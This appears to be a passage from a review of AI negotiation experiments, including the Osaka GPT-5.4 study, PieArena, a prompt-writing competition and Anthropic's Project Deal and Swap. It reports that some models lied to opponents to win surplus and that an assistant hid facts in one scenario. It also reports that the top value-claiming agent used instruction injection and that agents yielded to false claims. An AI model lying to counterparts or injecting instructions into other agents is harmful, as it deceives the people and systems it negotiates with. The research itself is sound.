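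No person bargained with an AI. Each kind of player earned its score against its own kind, and that score might not hold against other opponents. The Bayesian agents are the clearest example, because they accept any trade that leaves them even slightly better off. Suppose one of them values blue chips at 90 cents and offers two green chips for five blue ones. The proposer would gain $3.50, while a counterpart who values blue chips at 19 cents would gain 5 cents. A Bayesian counterpart would accept this, but a person who expects to swap chips one for one might well refuse.

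GPT-4o's score, by contrast, may overstate how well it would do against people. Its generous proposals did it little harm when the other players were equally generous, but the researchers warn that people may bargain more aggressively once they realise they are dealing with such agents.

The players in the game were anonymous strangers with cash at stake, which gave them a strong incentive to maximise their own gain. In a survey afterwards, 112 responses described that as the goal, but 56 described cooperation or fairness. A model told only to maximise its score therefore does not reproduce a motive that many people have.

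### How people treat an AI counterpart

People may also bargain differently because they know the counterpart is a machine. In the Osaka experiment, Fu and colleagues compared 26 people who bargained with each other and 26 who bargained with GPT-5.4. People made slightly lower opening offers to the AI. They also proposed an equal split in only 9 of 130 opening offers to the AI, compared with 27 of 130 to people.

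Whether an offer came from the AI or another person made almost no difference to how people answered it. They accepted 86.0% of the AI's opening offers of less than half and 85.3% of such offers from other people.

A third group of 26 also played against GPT-5.4, but the AI's points could be paid to a person. Each participant had an even chance of being paid for their own points or for those an AI agent had earned against someone else. These participants accepted 97.6% of the AI's opening offers of less than half, although they had a weaker financial reason to accept than the other groups because their own points counted only half the time. Their opening offers to the AI stayed the same, at 38 points on average.

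Commercial agents bargain on someone's behalf, so people may accept unequal terms from them more readily than they would in a test where nobody receives the AI's earnings. This depends on who benefits, however. In the Osaka study it was a fellow participant, and people may feel less sympathy for a large company.

Refused opening offers led to an impasse far more often between two people than between a person and GPT-5.4. Among pairs of people, the responder refused 15 of 130 opening offers, and 11 of those 15 negotiations ended in an impasse. When a person played GPT-5.4, the responder refused 38 of 260, and only 5 of those 38 negotiations ended in an impasse. The numbers are small, but the difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

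The counteroffers explain much of this. After refusing an offer, GPT-5.4 offered the other player an average of 58 of the 100 points. People in the same position offered 27 points to another person and 19 to the AI. GPT-5.4's counteroffers were close to the 60 points that a purely self-interested second player should offer at that stage. However, a player who keeps 42 points after one delay gets only 42 × 0.4, or about 17. In every case in this group, GPT-5.4 had turned down an offer worth more to it than its own counteroffer.

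If researchers replaced both people with GPT-5.4, most of these talks would probably recover after a refusal. The researchers might then conclude that a tough opening offer is fairly safe, even though it often leads to an impasse between two people.

Other experiments suggest that people's reactions depend on the setting. Borthakur and colleagues, whose work Fu and colleagues review, found that people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from a person, which differs from the result in Osaka. Shen and Jin found that people moved their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. Beliefs like these can't help or hurt an agent's results in tests against models alone unless the researchers build them into the simulation.

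### Business students against GPT-5

In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 bargain with both models and people. The people were students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school.

In the first exercise, a student sold a property to GPT-5, and they negotiated only the price. The main analysis covers 68 completed deals, balanced by who spoke first and whether GPT-5 had extra planning steps. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus and the students took the rest. Its share was significantly larger than theirs both with and without the extra steps.

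In the second exercise, the students negotiated a job offer with seven issues, having just received coaching on this kind of negotiation. In 40 deals, they took 53.8% of the surplus, and GPT-5 took the rest, again using the extra planning steps. That difference could easily be due to chance.

GPT-5's results against people are consistent with its results against other models, where it also led the ranking in price-only bargaining. But it was the only model that faced the students, so the experiment can't show whether the rest of the ranking would hold against people, for example whether a model that beats Claude Opus 4.5 in games between models would also outperform Opus 4.5 against people.

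Part of GPT-5's advantage on price could also come from the buyer's role, since the students were always the sellers. Having students sell the same property to other students would show how much. In the job exercise, some students were the recruiter and others the candidate, but they all completed it on their own time and may have had other help.

The rewards for lying are even less likely to carry over to negotiations with people. When models played each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share of the surplus. Some lied much more when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3% in negotiations with several issues and 50.4% in price-only bargaining, where many claims about costs or other offers can't be checked.

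The models in these games had no history with each other and faced no consequences after the exercise. A human supplier who discovers a lie can refuse to deal with the firm again and warn others. Models that earned a larger share tended to have worse reputation scores, so people might punish the behaviour that won points against models.

### Warm agents and satisfied counterparts

Vaccaro and colleagues' prompt-writing competition produced more negotiations between AI agents than any of these studies. In an early analysis of about 120,000 of them, a language model scored each entrant's prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and self-interest).

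Warm agents reached more deals but claimed less in each. When there were several issues to settle, avoiding impasses mattered more, and warm agents earned more points overall. Dominant agents earned more in the deals they reached, but those deals created less joint value. In the transcripts, warm agents thanked their counterparts more often, and dominant agents asked more direct questions.

These results match much of the advice in books on human negotiation, which makes it plausible that they hold for people. But the match isn't independent evidence, because the models learned from text people wrote and may be reproducing what such books describe.

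The researchers' main evidence that their results apply more widely comes from the 1,550 negotiations between people and the agents. People's satisfaction with an agent had a correlation of 0.54 with the satisfaction AI counterparts reported, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The AI ratings therefore account for about 29% of the variation in the human ratings, which makes them useful for a first selection of agents but a poor substitute for asking people.

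The correlation also concerns satisfaction, not results, so it doesn't show that warm agents reach more deals with people. There may be too little human data to settle that. Each agent had about six negotiations with people, and Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking would need at least 100 per agent.

Cohen and colleagues found a reason for caution in another scenario, in which an AI assistant hid facts to make a professional connection. Making the assistant warmer improved the language model's ratings of the conversation, but people rated the warmer assistant as less truthful and felt they had achieved less of what they wanted. People may see an assistant's friendliness as a sales technique when it is hiding facts.

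The agent that claimed the most value in the competition relied partly on instruction injection, which works on machines but not on people. It was also among the worst 4% of agents for counterpart satisfaction, which counted towards the final ranking.

The agent with the best combined results relied mostly on preparation. Its prompt made it analyse its role, priorities, price limits and the other side's likely interests before the talks, and then choose a strategy. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and the 93rd for claiming it, and left its counterparts unusually satisfied. This preparation seems more likely than the injection tactic to help against people, because it doesn't depend on a flaw in the counterpart.

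### When agents trade for people

In markets where buyers and sellers both send AI agents, an experiment between agents uses the same kind of opponent as the real market. The experiment still has to reflect the behaviour of the principals, who may have vague preferences, give odd instructions and judge the results by their own standards.

In Anthropic's Project Deal, AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, who listed more than 500 items and had a budget of $100 each. In the one market whose trades counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

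People whose agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 did clearly better on deals and prices than those with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
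| Satisfaction with a deal, on a seven-point scale | +0.22 | 0.378 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The price effects are large for such cheap goods. A gain of $2.68 is about 22% of the median price of $12, or 13% of the mean price of $20.05. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may be slightly too high, because they include only completed sales and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities.

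Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is not as strong as the evidence on prices. In the two randomized markets, 28 people had Opus in one and the weaker model in the other, and 17 of them preferred the results that Opus got. Even if two thirds of all such people preferred Opus's results, a sample of 28 would include 17 or fewer who did about a third of the time. The estimated difference in satisfaction is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to 0.7 points, which is compatible with no difference or with one that many people would notice.

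The fairness ratings were almost identical for the two models, but an average near the middle of the scale could include some deals that seemed unfair to the buyer and others that seemed unfair to the seller. Only 52 of the 69 participants finished the survey.

The participants were also unusual because they were volunteers at an AI company trading small items with colleagues. One told Claude that it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler. Their agents faced little of the pressure or deceit that a commercial agent might. The experiment is good evidence that a stronger model gets better prices for its principal in a friendly market, but it provides little evidence about whether a stronger model is better at resisting manipulation.

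Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or on their prices. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that difference came from their asking prices, which were about $26 higher on average. This seems to conflict with the competition, where prompts mattered a good deal. But the competition's entrants all used the same model and had time to test and refine detailed prompts, while most employees gave Claude only brief wishes in an interview. Anthropic also notes that Imas, Lee and Misra found in a 2025 study that people's prompts did affect how well their agents performed.

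Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) followed this up with the book exchange mentioned earlier. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude in a chat what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books themselves, so the researchers could check whether each agent had its principal's preferences right.

With ten books to rank, the agents put 61% of the pairs in the same order as their principals did, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the agents still got 39% of the pairs wrong.

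The agents traded well once trading began. According to Anthropic, the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. Most laboratory tests can't reveal this problem because researchers write the principal's exact preferences into the prompt, so an agent with a perfect score could still buy its principal something they don't want.

Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. The reruns used real people's preferences, but agents did all the bargaining. The results support using a strong model in a market of agents, but they don't show how much the choice of model would matter against a human.

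### Which findings people have tested

The table compares some of the main findings from AI opponents with the evidence from people.

| Finding with AI counterparts | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| Agents give in to pleas and false claims | Confirmed for older models in the 2023 car sale and Anthropic's AI-run shop |
| GPT-5 is a strong bargainer over price | Supported by the sessions with business students |
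| Some models bargain better than others | Largely untested, since only GPT-5 faced the students |
| Warm agents reach more deals | People's satisfaction partly matches that of AI counterparts, but the effect on deals is unconfirmed |
| A stronger model gets better prices | Confirmed with human principals, but not with human counterparts |
| Agents told what the other side wants fail to profit from it | Untested |
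| Training on outcomes helps a buyer under pressure | Untested |

The last two findings, from Cosentino and colleagues and from the reinforcement-learning experiment with Qwen3, differ in how much they depend on the opponent. An agent that concedes without asking for anything in return would probably do so with a person too, because the fault is in its own offers. The trained buyer is less certain to resist pressure from a person, because its opponents used only a few scripted kinds of pressure.

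Researchers could test both by randomly assigning the same agent to human and AI counterparts with the same goods, limits and information. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a similar experiment in which people negotiate with either a human or an AI. To test resistance to manipulation, the human counterparts would need enough time to look for weaknesses and pay that rises with their winnings. Researchers could then have an AI opponent use the tactics that worked and check whether it gets the same concessions. If it does, later tests could use the AI for those tactics and human participants only to find new ones.
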